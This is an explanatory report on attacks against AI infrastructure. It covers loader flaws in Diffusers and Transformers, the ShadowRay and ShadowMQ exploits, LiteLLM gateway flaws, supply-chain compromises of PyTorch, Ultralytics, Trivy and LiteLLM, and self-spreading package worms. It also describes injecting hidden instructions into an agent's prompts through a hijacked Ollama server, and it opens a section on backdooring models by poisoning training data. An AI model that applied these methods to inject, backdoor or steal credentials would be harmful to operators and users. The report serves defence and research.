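In the researchers' tests, an attacker had about 0.3 seconds to make the change. That is too short to target a particular person, but an attacker who controls a popular repository could make and undo the change repeatedly. Suppose 10,000 people a day download a model for the first time, at even intervals. A download would begin every 8.6 seconds, so a change made at a random moment would have roughly a 3.5% chance of affecting someone. The attacker would need about 29 attempts, on average, for each victim.

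The other flaws in Diffusers did not require such timing. In one, the check and the loader handled an empty setting differently, so the loader ran a file that the check had not recognised as outside code. In another, a user combined a model with code from a second repository, and the check looked only at the files in the model's repository. The check did not run at all if the model was already on the user's disk. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Diffusers package* explains that the check was part of the download step, when it should have been at the point where the library loads code.

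Hugging Face moved it there in version 0.38.0, released on April 30, 2026, about three months before Zaban and Shani published their account on July 27. Users who had updated by then were safe from these flaws. The Hacker News, which reported on the flaws in August, lists precautions for people who can't update, such as searching a downloaded model for unexpected Python files.

Zaban and Shani found a related problem in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for language models. After a user agrees to run a repository's code, some parts of the library may fetch a newer version of that code than the one the user inspected. Transformers prints a warning but runs the code anyway.

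A separate flaw in Transformers is less serious. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, described it in *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (September 1, 2026). In versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1, one function saves a repository's Python file on the user's disk before asking for permission. If the user refuses, the code does not run, but the file stays, so an attacker would need a second step to do any damage. CERT/CC is concerned that on a system that reuses its storage, a trusted model might later load the file by mistake. There was no fix when the note appeared, and CERT/CC advised users to clear the folder where these files are saved from time to time.

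### Flagged models in other people's code

None of these tests shows how often developers load risky models. Nguyen and colleagues' study comes closest, covering 16,977 flagged models from a January 2026 snapshot of a database run by the security company Protect AI. The company's scanner flags a model if loading the file could run code, if the model's structure seems to contain a backdoor, or if the model could do something unsafe while running.

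A flagged model may be harmless, because a scanner often can't tell an attack from a harmless use of the same function. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners, including ModelScan, Protect AI's open-source scanner. ModelScan wrongly flagged all 21 harmless files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", most of them versions of YOLO. The flagged model with the most descendants in the study by Nguyen and colleagues is also a version of YOLO. Some of the 16,977 models are therefore probably harmless, but the test doesn't show how many.

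The 3,757 flagged models found in public code appear in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories. The most common, a tiny test model from Hugging Face, appears 976 times in 350 repositories. Developers use it mainly in automatic checks of their own software, not in finished products.

Developers had adapted 136 of the flagged models into 419 new models, 43 of which were also flagged. Of the 24 models adapted from the popular sentiment model, only four had switched to safetensors. On Hugging Face, 1,239 public web applications referred to at least one flagged model.

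Nguyen and colleagues then examined how programs use the models. They left out test files, which also removed most uses of the tiny test model, and kept 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories. They used software to turn each file into a graph of how data moves through the code and to search the graphs for recurring patterns. Usually the code passed the model's name straight to a loading function or stored it in a variable first. Some code loaded the model only under some condition, such as when there was no saved copy. No pattern included a check of where the model came from or whether its file had changed.

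The team also looked for code that loads a flagged model in a way that could trigger the flagged problem. It found 553 such places, 533 of which involved code that could run during loading. In 272 of the 533, the loading function offered no safeguard. In the other 261, the developer had disabled the safeguard or not enabled it.

The last figure may overstate the danger. PyTorch 2.6 and later restrict loading by default, even when a program doesn't mention it, so some of the 261 places may be safe with those versions. The study also did not run any of the programs, so it provides no evidence of actual attacks.

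The lack of checks is easier to interpret, because it doesn't depend on whether the flags are right. Tools for installing ordinary software can record a fingerprint of each package, a short code computed from its contents, and reject a file that doesn't match. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models. Hugging Face lets users request a fixed version of a repository and recommends doing so, but its libraries fetch the latest version by default. Using a fixed version would have prevented the timing attack on Diffusers, because both requests would have returned the same files. It would not help if that version was malicious from the start, and a digital signature would show only who had published it.

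## How do attackers break into the servers that run AI?

Many AI servers run commands for anyone who can send them a message, so an attacker doesn't need someone to load a malicious model file. Developers wrote these servers for private networks, where every machine belongs to the same team, and gave them no login or weak permission checks. This becomes dangerous once strangers can reach the server.

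Attackers can reach an AI server in several ways. Its operator may let it accept connections from every network its machine is on, including the internet. An intruder who has taken over one office computer can often reach servers elsewhere in the building. A web page open in a developer's browser can sometimes send messages to a server on the same machine.

News about such flaws tends not to distinguish between researchers finding a flaw, strangers being able to reach servers that have it, and attackers using it. The evidence that a flaw exists is usually a CVE record, and the evidence that strangers can reach affected servers is usually a scan of the internet. The best public source on whether attackers have used a flaw is often CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws only if the agency has evidence of attacks.

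### Ray and the missing login

Ray is an open-source framework, developed by the American company Anyscale, that spreads work across a cluster of machines. A user submits a piece of code, called a job, and Ray runs it on whichever machines have room. For years Ray had no login, so anyone who could reach a cluster could run code on it. Researchers reported this in 2023 as CVE-2023-48022.

Anyscale replied in its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that Ray's lack of a login was neither a vulnerability nor a bug. It argued that Ray's purpose is to run other people's code, and that operators must keep untrusted machines away from the cluster. The company had not added a login because it feared users would rely on it too much and neglect to secure the surrounding network. It accepted that others could reasonably disagree, and promised to add a login as an extra layer of security.

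The login arrived two years later, in version 2.52.0, but was off unless the operator turned it on. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) still marks the flaw as disputed, and according to its *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), users of version 2.52.0 and later can choose to require a token. The security company VulnCheck registered the off-by-default login as a new vulnerability in November 2025. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*, the CVE programme withdrew the entry within a week, partly because the default did not count as a flaw under Anyscale's own security model. Anyscale planned to turn the login on by default in a later release.

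A login would have kept out the attackers, who were strangers, though Anyscale is right that it would not restrict what authorised users can do. The security company Oligo made the first attacks public in March 2024 and named them ShadowRay. Attackers had been using exposed clusters since late 2023 to mine cryptocurrency and steal credentials and data.

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe a larger campaign by a different group, which Oligo observed in November 2025 and which may have begun in September 2024. It worked roughly as follows:

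1. The attackers sent small jobs to many Ray servers, telling each to contact an address that the attackers were watching. Any server that did so would run a stranger's code.
2. They sent those servers a program that counted the available processors and looked for cloud credentials.
3. They used Ray's own scheduler to run their software on every machine in the cluster.
4. The software mined cryptocurrency under the names of ordinary system processes. It used only about 60% of the processors, to avoid notice, and shut down rival groups' miners.
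5. Infected machines fetched the latest version of the software every 15 minutes from the code-hosting site GitLab.

GitLab removed the attackers' account on November 5, and they had moved to GitHub by November 10. When their GitHub page came down a week later, they opened another the same day. Lumelsky and Elbaz infer from the comments in the software that a language model wrote parts of it.

The best-documented harm is stolen computing time. The attackers looked for clusters with Nvidia A100 chips, which each cost $3 to $4 an hour to rent, or roughly $2,200 to $2,900 a month. They also had direct command-line access to some clusters, in one case for 22 hours. Lumelsky and Elbaz warn that the same botnet (a network of hijacked machines) could steal data or flood other sites with traffic. The abstract of a June 2026 talk at a conference of OWASP (2026), a non-profit software security organisation,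 describes the campaign as still active and growing.

### Reaching a private server through a browser

Attackers could sometimes reach Ray even when it was not exposed to the internet. OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) describes a flaw, rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity, that let a malicious website reach Ray on a developer's own machine if the developer used Firefox or Safari. The attack relied on DNS rebinding.

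Browsers normally limit what a page from one site can do with another site, and they tell sites apart by name. An attacker can point a name they own to a server with a malicious page, then switch it to the visitor's own machine. The browser still treats both as one site, so the page can send jobs to the visitor's copy of Ray. Ray's developers had tried to block requests from browsers by checking whether the line identifying the requesting program began with "Mozilla". Paganini (2026) explains in *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* that this check was unreliable because that line can change.

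Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw, which became public in November 2025. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on August 17, 2026, almost nine months later. The listing confirms that attackers used the flaw, but doesn't show how often or against whom. Old copies may survive partly because operators don't know they have them. Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026) points out that Ray often arrives as a Python package inside an AI project, and so may be missing from a company's list of applications.

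Researchers at Oasis Security found a similar way to break into Ollama, a popular open-source program for running language models locally. According to SC Media's *Nvidia NemoClaw vulnerability allows full control of AI agent’s local model server*, a malicious website could use DNS rebinding to take over the Ollama server behind NemoClaw, an Nvidia tool for AI agents. The attacker could then add hidden instructions to every message the agent sent to its model. No attacks of this kind have been reported.

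### Unsafe messages and copied code

A large model may not fit on one machine, so inference servers often divide the work among several processes that exchange messages. Some developers packed these messages with pickle, so anyone who can send a message to one of these servers can make it run commands, just as a malicious model file can.

vLLM had this problem in its connection to Mooncake, a system for sharing a model's intermediate results between machines. Tenable's *CVE-2025-29783* (2025) reports a fix in version 0.8.0, in March 2025. A month later, GitLab's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) described a similar flaw in the same connection. In both cases the server accepted messages from every network the machine was on, when it needed them only from its partner machines. Only operators who used Mooncake were at risk.

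Oligo Security found the same mistake in one inference project after another and named the pattern ShadowMQ. The projects used ZeroMQ, an open-source messaging library. Its Python version has a convenient function that receives a message and unpacks it with pickle in one step. This was the position in November 2025:

| Project | What its developers did |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024 |
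| vLLM | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that each message comes from a holder of a secret key |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with a format that holds only data |
| SGLang | Made incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | Had not fixed it |

The same vulnerability appears in several projects partly because developers copied code. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Oligo traced Modular's version to both vLLM and SGLang. Copying may not explain every case, since two teams that had never seen each other's code could easily pick the same convenient function, especially as its documentation barely covered the dangers.

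A flaw in copied code is harder to clean up than a flaw in a shared dependency. When a library's developers fix a flaw, every project that depends on the library can get the fix by updating. Package managers don't list a copied file as a dependency, and fixing the original doesn't change the copies, so somebody has to find and repair each one separately. A fix to vLLM, for example, leaves the copied flaw in SGLang.

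The pattern continued in 2026, when Orca Security found three more flaws of this kind in SGLang. Two of them let strangers run code if the operator had made certain features reachable over a network. OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) describes another in ktransformers, whose developers have since fixed it. LMDeploy checked that a message was of the expected type only after pickle had unpacked it, by which time any malicious code would already have run. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* lists versions from 0.9.2 up to the fix in 0.16.0 as affected.

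Oligo broke into TensorRT-LLM and Max Server in its own tests but reports no criminal use of the ShadowMQ flaws. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ connection points on the open internet by searching for the greeting that ZeroMQ sends when a connection opens. Some clearly belonged to working inference servers, but the number of vulnerable AI servers is unknown because plenty of software unrelated to AI also uses ZeroMQ, and the greeting doesn't show whether a program uses pickle.

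### Features that run code by design

Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI applications by connecting blocks on a screen. Users can write their own blocks in Python, and Langflow checks the code for errors. In versions before 1.3.0, this check required no login and ran part of the code, a flaw known as CVE-2025-3248. Python evaluates some parts of a function, such as the default values of its inputs, when the function is defined, so an attacker could put commands there and the check would run them.

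Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 466 reachable Langflow servers in May 2025, the same month CISA listed a flaw in Langflow as exploited. Attackers used the flaw to install Flodrix, a program that uses infected servers to flood other sites with traffic. A few hundred servers were evidently enough to attract attackers. Langflow version 1.3.0 put the vulnerable check behind a login.

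A login helps less when any user can reach a feature meant for administrators. Many AI tools now support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. One kind of MCP connection starts a program on the server, so its settings include the command to run. The security-testing company Pentest-Tools lists a flaw of this type, published in October 2026, in Langflow 1.8.3 and 1.9.0. An attacker needs an account to exploit it, and the flaw was not in CISA's catalogue.

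Attackers did use a similar flaw in LiteLLM, the gateway that passes requests from applications to AI models. LiteLLM let users test an MCP connection before saving it, and the test ran whatever command the settings contained. The test required a valid key, but not an administrator's. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026), CISA confirmed in June 2026 that attackers were exploiting the flaw and gave federal agencies two weeks to deal with it. No details of the attacks were public.

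Researchers at Horizon3.ai showed that an attacker could exploit the LiteLLM flaw without a key by using a separate flaw in Starlette, a library that LiteLLM uses to handle web requests, to get past the key check. The LiteLLM flaw could therefore be dangerous even if all of an operator's users were trusted employees. It is not known whether real attackers combined the two flaws. LiteLLM 1.83.7 limits the test to administrators and uses a newer version of Starlette.

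### A gateway that holds many credentials

Attackers can gain more by breaking into a gateway than into a single model server. A company that uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may keep its API keys for all three in a gateway such as LiteLLM, and every prompt and answer passes through it. In a hospital, these could include patients' notes.

The security company Check Point published two LiteLLM flaws in October 2026. In CVE-2026-35029, the function that changes the gateway's settings did not check whether the user was an administrator. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, someone with read-only access could therefore read files on the server, replace the administrator's credentials and make the gateway download and run outside code. CVE-2026-59823 let users choose where the gateway sent its requests, so attackers could direct them to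 their own server, collect the provider keys and run up bills on the organisation's accounts.

An application security manager quoted by Infosecurity Magazine calls both mistakes "familiar application security failures". Check Point showed what an attacker could do with them, but did not show that anyone had done it. Fixes had been available for about six months when it published the details. The second fix, in version 1.83.9, came out on April 17, according to Clubic's *LiteLLM*.

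That update did not fix every flaw. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Obsidian Security found three more that, chained together, let someone with an ordinary default account become an administrator and run code on the server. Obsidian rated the chain's severity 9.9 out of 10. The full set of fixes came in version 1.83.14, released on May 2, so an operator who had updated on April 17 was still vulnerable. None of these flaws involved the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026, in which attackers tampered with the package itself.

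### Memory errors in llama.cpp and Ollama

Missing logins also make ordinary programming errors much more dangerous. llama.cpp is an open-source program, written in C and C++, that runs language models on anything from a laptop to a server. Its optional RPC server spreads a model over several machines. The RPC server has no login, and the project's documentation calls it "fragile and insecure" and warns against using it on an open network.

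The RPC server keeps tables of numbers in reserved areas of memory. When another machine asks it to copy a table, it should first check that the copy fits inside the right area. In CVE-2026-137567, published on November 26, 2026, the server skipped this check if the destination table had no elements. An attacker could use such a request to overwrite other parts of memory, which might crash the server or let the attacker run code. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) gives a severity of 9.8, while *CVE-2026-137567* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) lists 9.3 under a newer version of the scoring system.

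The high score is a poor guide to how many people are in danger. Someone who runs llama.cpp on a single machine and has never started the RPC server is not affected. The developers released a fix, build b12658, two days before the announcement, and Faisal reports no known attacks as of November 27.

The component's record is more worrying than this one flaw. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) describes an error published in April in which the server skipped its memory checks when a different value was zero. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-39909* (2026) describes another, in which the server kept using memory it had already released. The developers fixed these in builds b8492 and b8585. The November flaw affects only builds from b11450 onwards, so it was introduced after both fixes. Faisal cites an analysis counting it as the third critical flaw in the component in about five weeks.

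A memory error can also leak data without giving an attacker control. In Ollama versions before 0.17.1, a stranger could upload a model file that declared more data than it contained. While converting the file, the server read past the end of the data and copied whatever was next in memory into the new model. The attacker could then have the server send that model to an outside address. According to The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026), the copied memory could include keys and other users' conversations. Ollama's programming language normally prevents such errors, but this part of the code bypassed its protections.

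### How many servers are exposed?

Published counts of Ray servers exposed to the internet are rough. Lumelsky and Elbaz say in one place that there were more than 230,000 in November 2025, and in another that there were over 200,000. Both figures appear to come from Shodan, a search engine that contacts addresses across the internet and records which software responds. Lumelsky and Elbaz also describe the growth since early 2024 both as a rise from a few thousand and as a tenfold increase, but a tenfold increase would imply a starting point of about 20,000.

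Some of the servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and only a portion were confirmed as vulnerable or already compromised. The OWASP abstract repeats the figure of 230,000 seven months later, so it may not be a new count. Oligo sells protection for such systems, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking big. Even a tenth of the published number would be enough for a large botnet.

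The Hacker News reports that the memory leak in Ollama probably affected over 300,000 servers worldwide. That figure is an estimate of how many servers were vulnerable, not how many had data stolen.

Download figures are a poor substitute for scans. ITPro reports that LiteLLM has 97 million downloads a month, while Infosecurity Magazine, writing about the same two flaws, reports almost 100,000. Even an accurate total would not show which copies run as gateways that outsiders can reach.

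These counts aren't broken down by industry, so they can't show how many servers belong to hospitals, utilities or banks. Lumelsky and Elbaz mention start-ups, research laboratories and cloud systems among the owners of exposed Ray servers. Internet scans also miss servers reachable only from inside an organisation. Faisal warns that operators often expose llama.cpp's RPC server to a broader internal network than they realise, where an intruder on any machine could reach it.

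## How does one hijacked package reach thousands of users?

A hijacked package can reach thousands of users because their machines download it, often automatically, from a source the users trust. The attacker doesn't have to find and reach each machine, as they would to break into an AI server. Users downloaded malicious versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times in about two and a half hours in March 2026.

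### From source code to installation

Most open-source AI projects release new versions in five steps, and an attacker can enter at any of them:

| Step | What normally happens | How an attacker can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Source repository | Maintainers, the people who run a project, approve changes to the code on a site such as GitHub and label each finished version | Take over a maintainer's account and change the code, or move a version label to different code |
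| Automated build | A temporary machine tests the code, scans it for flaws and packs it into a file | Trick the machine into running a command, or tamper with a tool it uses |
| Publishing credential | The build machine proves to the registry that it may publish for the project | Steal the credential and upload a package directly |
| Package registry | A public site stores the package for anyone to download | Register a name that people or programs will confuse with a real package |
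| Automatic installation | A package manager fetches the newest version that the user's settings allow, plus its dependencies | Wait, since many machines will install the malicious version unprompted |

The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can open an account and publish under an unused name. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), people create 700 to 800 new projects there every day, so its staff can't inspect each one before release.

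The package on the registry doesn't have to match the source code on GitHub. An attacker who enters after the first step can leave the public code untouched, so someone who reads it will find nothing wrong.

### A name clash in PyTorch's nightly builds

PyTorch's developers publish experimental "nightly" builds for people who want the latest changes. In December 2022 these builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which the developers kept on their own download site. They had not registered the name on PyPI, which left users open to an attack called dependency confusion. An attacker uploaded a package to PyPI under the same name, and the package manager pip checked both sites and installed the attacker's version.

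Linux users who installed a nightly build with pip between December 25 and December 30 got the malicious package. When a program loaded it, the package collected details of the machine, files from the user's home folder and SSH keys, which let people log in to other machines. It sent this data to the attacker inside DNS queries, which computers use to look up internet addresses.

The attacker did not have to steal a credential or change any of PyTorch's code. The damage was limited because most people use PyTorch's stable releases, which were unaffected. PyTorch's developers renamed the dependency and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI. Someone who claimed responsibility called the attack security research and said they had deleted the data.

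### An abused build system at Ultralytics

The company Ultralytics publishes the object-detection model YOLO11. According to TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware*, the company's software had hundreds of thousands of downloads a day when attackers hijacked it in December 2024.

GitHub lets strangers propose changes to a project. Ultralytics' build system responded to these proposals automatically, with some of the project's permissions. The attacker hid a command in the name of a proposed change, and the build system pasted that name into a script and ran the script. The attacker then tampered with files that the build system kept for reuse, and the next release included them. No maintainer had approved the malicious code, and it never appeared in the project's source. PyPI now warns developers that automatic triggers like the one Ultralytics used are difficult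 to use safely.

Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 installed a program that mines cryptocurrency. Ultralytics removed them and released version 8.3.43, but users soon reported malicious code in 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 as well. PyPI traced the later two to an old publishing token that Ultralytics had not revoked. The attacker therefore got in first through the build system and then through the token, so securing the build system stopped only the first kind of attack.

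A cryptocurrency miner is fairly easy to notice because it slows the computer down. The attackers who reached LiteLLM in 2026 wanted credentials, which they could copy in seconds and use later.

### How a security scanner led to LiteLLM

Trivy is an open-source scanner from the company Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Developers often run it automatically during a build, where it may be able to read the same secrets as the other tools. The attack went through Trivy to LiteLLM:

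1. In late February 2026, attackers exploited a badly configured part of Trivy's build system and stole a powerful access token.
2. On March 1, Trivy's developers announced the theft and replaced their credentials, but they missed some.
3. On March 19, the attackers used a credential that still worked to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4.
4. LiteLLM's build system ran a malicious copy of Trivy, which read the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI.
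5. On March 24, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later.

The first three steps come from Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), which also reports that the attackers changed trivy-action, a component that runs Trivy inside GitHub's build service. They moved 76 of its 77 version labels to malicious code, so projects set to use an old version received the malware. The malicious script stole credentials and then ran the real scan, so developers saw the results they expected. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) rates the severity of the compromise at 9.4 out of 10.

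Aqua's developers removed the malicious files within hours on March 19, but the attackers regained access and published two more malicious versions on March 22. Aqua's paid product was unaffected because it incorporates changes from the open version only after a delay and a security review.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) describe three weaknesses that exposed LiteLLM, the company they run. The build system did not specify which version of the Trivy scanner to use. All its steps shared one environment, so Trivy could read credentials meant only for publishing. Those credentials were also long-lived, so the attackers could use them days after stealing them. Fixing any one of these would probably have stopped the attack on LiteLLM.

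Dholakia and Jaff present this as their understanding of events. PyPI gives the same explanation and reports that attackers used a token exposed through Trivy to publish malicious versions of another package, telnyx. The malware in Trivy contained the name of a criminal group, TeamPCP. Aqua cautioned that the name could be a false lead but found the link plausible because the malware resembled the group's earlier tools.

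### What the malicious versions took

Both versions of LiteLLM searched the machine for credentials, including SSH keys, database passwords and keys for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts. They encrypted what they found and sent it to internet addresses the attackers controlled. One, models.litellm.cloud, looked as if it belonged to LiteLLM.

In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the part of LiteLLM that runs a gateway, so it did not run for developers who used only the rest of the library. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, even for a program that never uses LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* explains that pip runs on Python, so installing the package was enough to start the malware.

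The malware also tried to spread inside an organisation. Many companies run their software with Kubernetes, an open-source system that manages programs across a cluster of machines. If the malware found a Kubernetes credential, it read the secrets stored for the whole cluster. It then tried to start a program with full privileges on every machine and leave the attackers a way back in. A hospital could therefore lose control of several servers because one of them had installed LiteLLM.

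### How a bug exposed the attack

An engineer at FutureSearch, a company that makes AI research tools, discovered the attack when a computer crashed. The engineer was using the coding tool Cursor with a plug-in that needed LiteLLM, so the package manager downloaded version 1.82.8 as a transitive dependency. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) traces the crash to a mistake by the attackers. The startup file launched a second copy of Python to steal data, but that copy ran the startup file again and launched a third, and the copies multiplied until the computer ran out of resources.

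PyPI received the first of 13 reports an hour and 19 minutes after the upload. If the malware had worked as intended, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

The attackers also tried to suppress the warning. Someone with access to a maintainer's account closed the public discussion on GitHub, and hundreds of automated accounts filled it with spam. FutureSearch cites an analysis by the researcher Rami McCarthy, who found that 76% of these accounts had also spammed earlier discussions of the Trivy attack.

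### How long the packages were available

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while FutureSearch reports 46 minutes, ending at 11:25 UTC. PyPI reports two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which would mean they were available until about 13:11.

PyPI's figure is the most reliable because PyPI carried out the quarantine. It also fits better with Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026), which reports that FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48, 23 minutes after the packages had supposedly gone at 11:25. Anyone who checked only for installations before 11:25 could have missed later ones.

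The shorter window also explains the lower download count that circulated at first. FutureSearch counted 46,996 malicious downloads in 46 minutes, roughly 1,000 a minute, while PyPI counted over 119,000 in the whole period, nearly 800 a minute.

### From downloads to infected machines

LiteLLM had 95 million downloads in the month before the attack, or roughly 130,000 an hour, according to NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026). If a malicious version were available for three hours, there would be about 400,000 LiteLLM downloads in that time.

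The figure of 400,000 includes downloads of every version of LiteLLM, so it is not a count of infected machines. Many users specify an older version, and this protected them. At the same monthly rate, there would have been about 330,000 downloads in the actual window of two hours and 32 minutes. The 119,000 malicious downloads are a little over a third of that total. PyPI used a lower estimate of normal traffic and concluded that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest.

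Second, machines download the same package repeatedly. A build service often starts with an empty machine and installs everything again each time a developer changes the code. If a company runs 50 builds in three hours, it adds 50 downloads to the count but is only one victim.

Cached copies are harder to account for. A machine that reuses a copy of LiteLLM from before the attack is safe and doesn't add to the download count. But if a company's shared cache fetched the malicious version once, it could pass that version to many machines while PyPI recorded a single download. The download count can therefore overstate or understate the number of affected machines, although repeated automated downloads probably inflate it more than shared caches reduce it.

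Finally, some downloads never ran the malware. In the period FutureSearch studied, 31% of the malicious downloads were of version 1.82.7, whose malware ran only if a program loaded the gateway.

FutureSearch also examined the 2,337 packages on PyPI that list LiteLLM as a direct dependency. Of these, 2,054 (88%) allowed the malicious releases. Most set only a minimum version, which allowed any later release. Installing one of these packages could therefore install the malware too.

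The share of actual downloads that were malicious was much lower than 88%, partly because many developers use a lock file, which records the exact version of every dependency. A lock file protects the developer's own builds but not other people who install the finished package, because their package managers choose versions afresh.

### Who was affected

The best-documented victim is Mercor, an American start-up that recruits experts to help train AI models. Its customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Mercor confirmed the breach on April 1, 2026. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that the company described itself as one of thousands of affected firms. The criminal group Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's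 data, but Mercor did not confirm this.

The Next Web (2026) reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor and that a class action lawsuit covers more than 40,000 people. The stolen data may include details of how leading AI companies train their models. Mercor's customers could therefore lose secrets in this attack without installing LiteLLM themselves.

In August 2026 the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data. Its report, *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026), links 118,829 records from build machines to 2,488 company domains, an average of 48 per domain. That average is consistent with repeated builds inflating the download count. The domains include those of the telephone companies BT and Orange and the industrial manufacturer Siemens.

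A company's domain in the archive is weaker evidence than the company's own confirmation. For example, Hudson Rock found that records with an email address from the broadcaster SiriusXM came from a subsidiary, AdsWizz. A leaked key from a telephone company's build machine also doesn't show that the attackers reached its network equipment.

Hudson Rock attributes the whole archive to LiteLLM, but some of it may have come from Trivy, since the malware in Trivy also stole secrets from build machines. TechRadar's *Massive supply chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that CloudSEK, another security company, counted 434,000 affected build pipelines. The archive contains 433,909 files, so CloudSEK's figure is probably a count of files rather than separate pipelines.

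No reliable total exists for the credentials stolen through LiteLLM alone. The Australian Federal Police estimate that TeamPCP's whole campaign took over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data from more than 1,000 organisations. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) reports these figures, along with a clean-up cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The police arrested two men in Western Australia on August 26 and charged them with computer offences.

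Removing a package from a registry doesn't cancel the keys it has already stolen. TechRadar reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some keys from the leak and found they still worked, although the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them.

### LiteLLM is hijacked again

After March, LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their release process, separating the build steps and replacing their long-lived PyPI token with short-lived credentials. Attackers still published a malicious version on October 21, 2026.

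The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) traces the attack to May 27, when the project accidentally published a file containing the master key to an experimental system. The team noticed and marked the key for revocation but didn't revoke it. On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter that system and take a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account. With that access, the attacker obtained tokens from two engineers.

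Releases normally required approval from an account tied to a particular device, which should have stopped this one. Earlier that week, the team had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that its own system "built, signed and published" the malicious version, 1.107.0, so the signature was genuine and gave users no warning. In March, the official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of LiteLLM with its dependencies, had been safe because it used fixed versions. This time the attackers replaced it too.

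The package was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The Vanguard USA reports about 49,000 downloads. The malware again ran whenever Python started. About four and a half hours after the data left victims' systems, the attacker began testing stolen Amazon keys to see which AI models the keys gave access to. Criminals can use such keys to run models at the victim's expense.

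### Packages that spread by themselves

Attackers can sometimes use a stolen credential to publish another package, as happened with LiteLLM after the Trivy compromise. That package can steal more credentials, and the cycle repeats. Krebs on Security's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026) describes this as TeamPCP's main tactic. A worm, which is malware that copies itself, repeats the cycle without a person choosing each target.

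The Shai-Hulud worm infected more than 180 npm packages in September 2025. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for credentials. If these allowed it to publish on npm, it added itself to the developer's packages and released new versions. It then searched the machines of people who installed those versions. The worm also posted stolen secrets publicly on GitHub and made victims' private repositories public, so other criminals could use them too.

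The spread of such a worm depends on how many new packages each infected package infects. If the average is two, one infected package would lead to about 1,000 new infections in the tenth round. If registries remove infected packages and cancel credentials quickly enough to bring the average below one, the worm dies out.

There is no sign that TeamPCP was behind the original Shai-Hulud, and the group copied the worm later, according to Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido quoted by Help Net Security. News reports nonetheless often attribute the original to TeamPCP. Eriksen considers the group's members "not especially sophisticated" and attributes their success to how quickly they adopt other people's methods. Copying became easier in May 2026, when the source code of a later version of Shai-Hulud appeared online. Another self-spreading package, Miasma, followed in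 June.

Self-spreading malware has reached AI projects. In May 2026, a variant known as Mini Shai-Hulud infected over 170 npm packages and two on PyPI. One of the PyPI packages was the official Python library for connecting software to the language models of Mistral AI, a French developer. LiteLLM also connects to Mistral's models but was unaffected because it doesn't use that library to send its requests.

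## Can the model itself be sabotaged?

An attacker can make a model give wrong answers without attacking the computer it runs on. A sabotaged model might underestimate electricity demand or write code with a security hole, while the server shows no sign of a break-in. The attacker can poison the model's training data, alter its weights after training, or alter the code that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs.

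The aim is often to plant a backdoor that only a chosen trigger activates. Nearly all the evidence comes from laboratory experiments.

### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, which anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%, which is impractical for the largest models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

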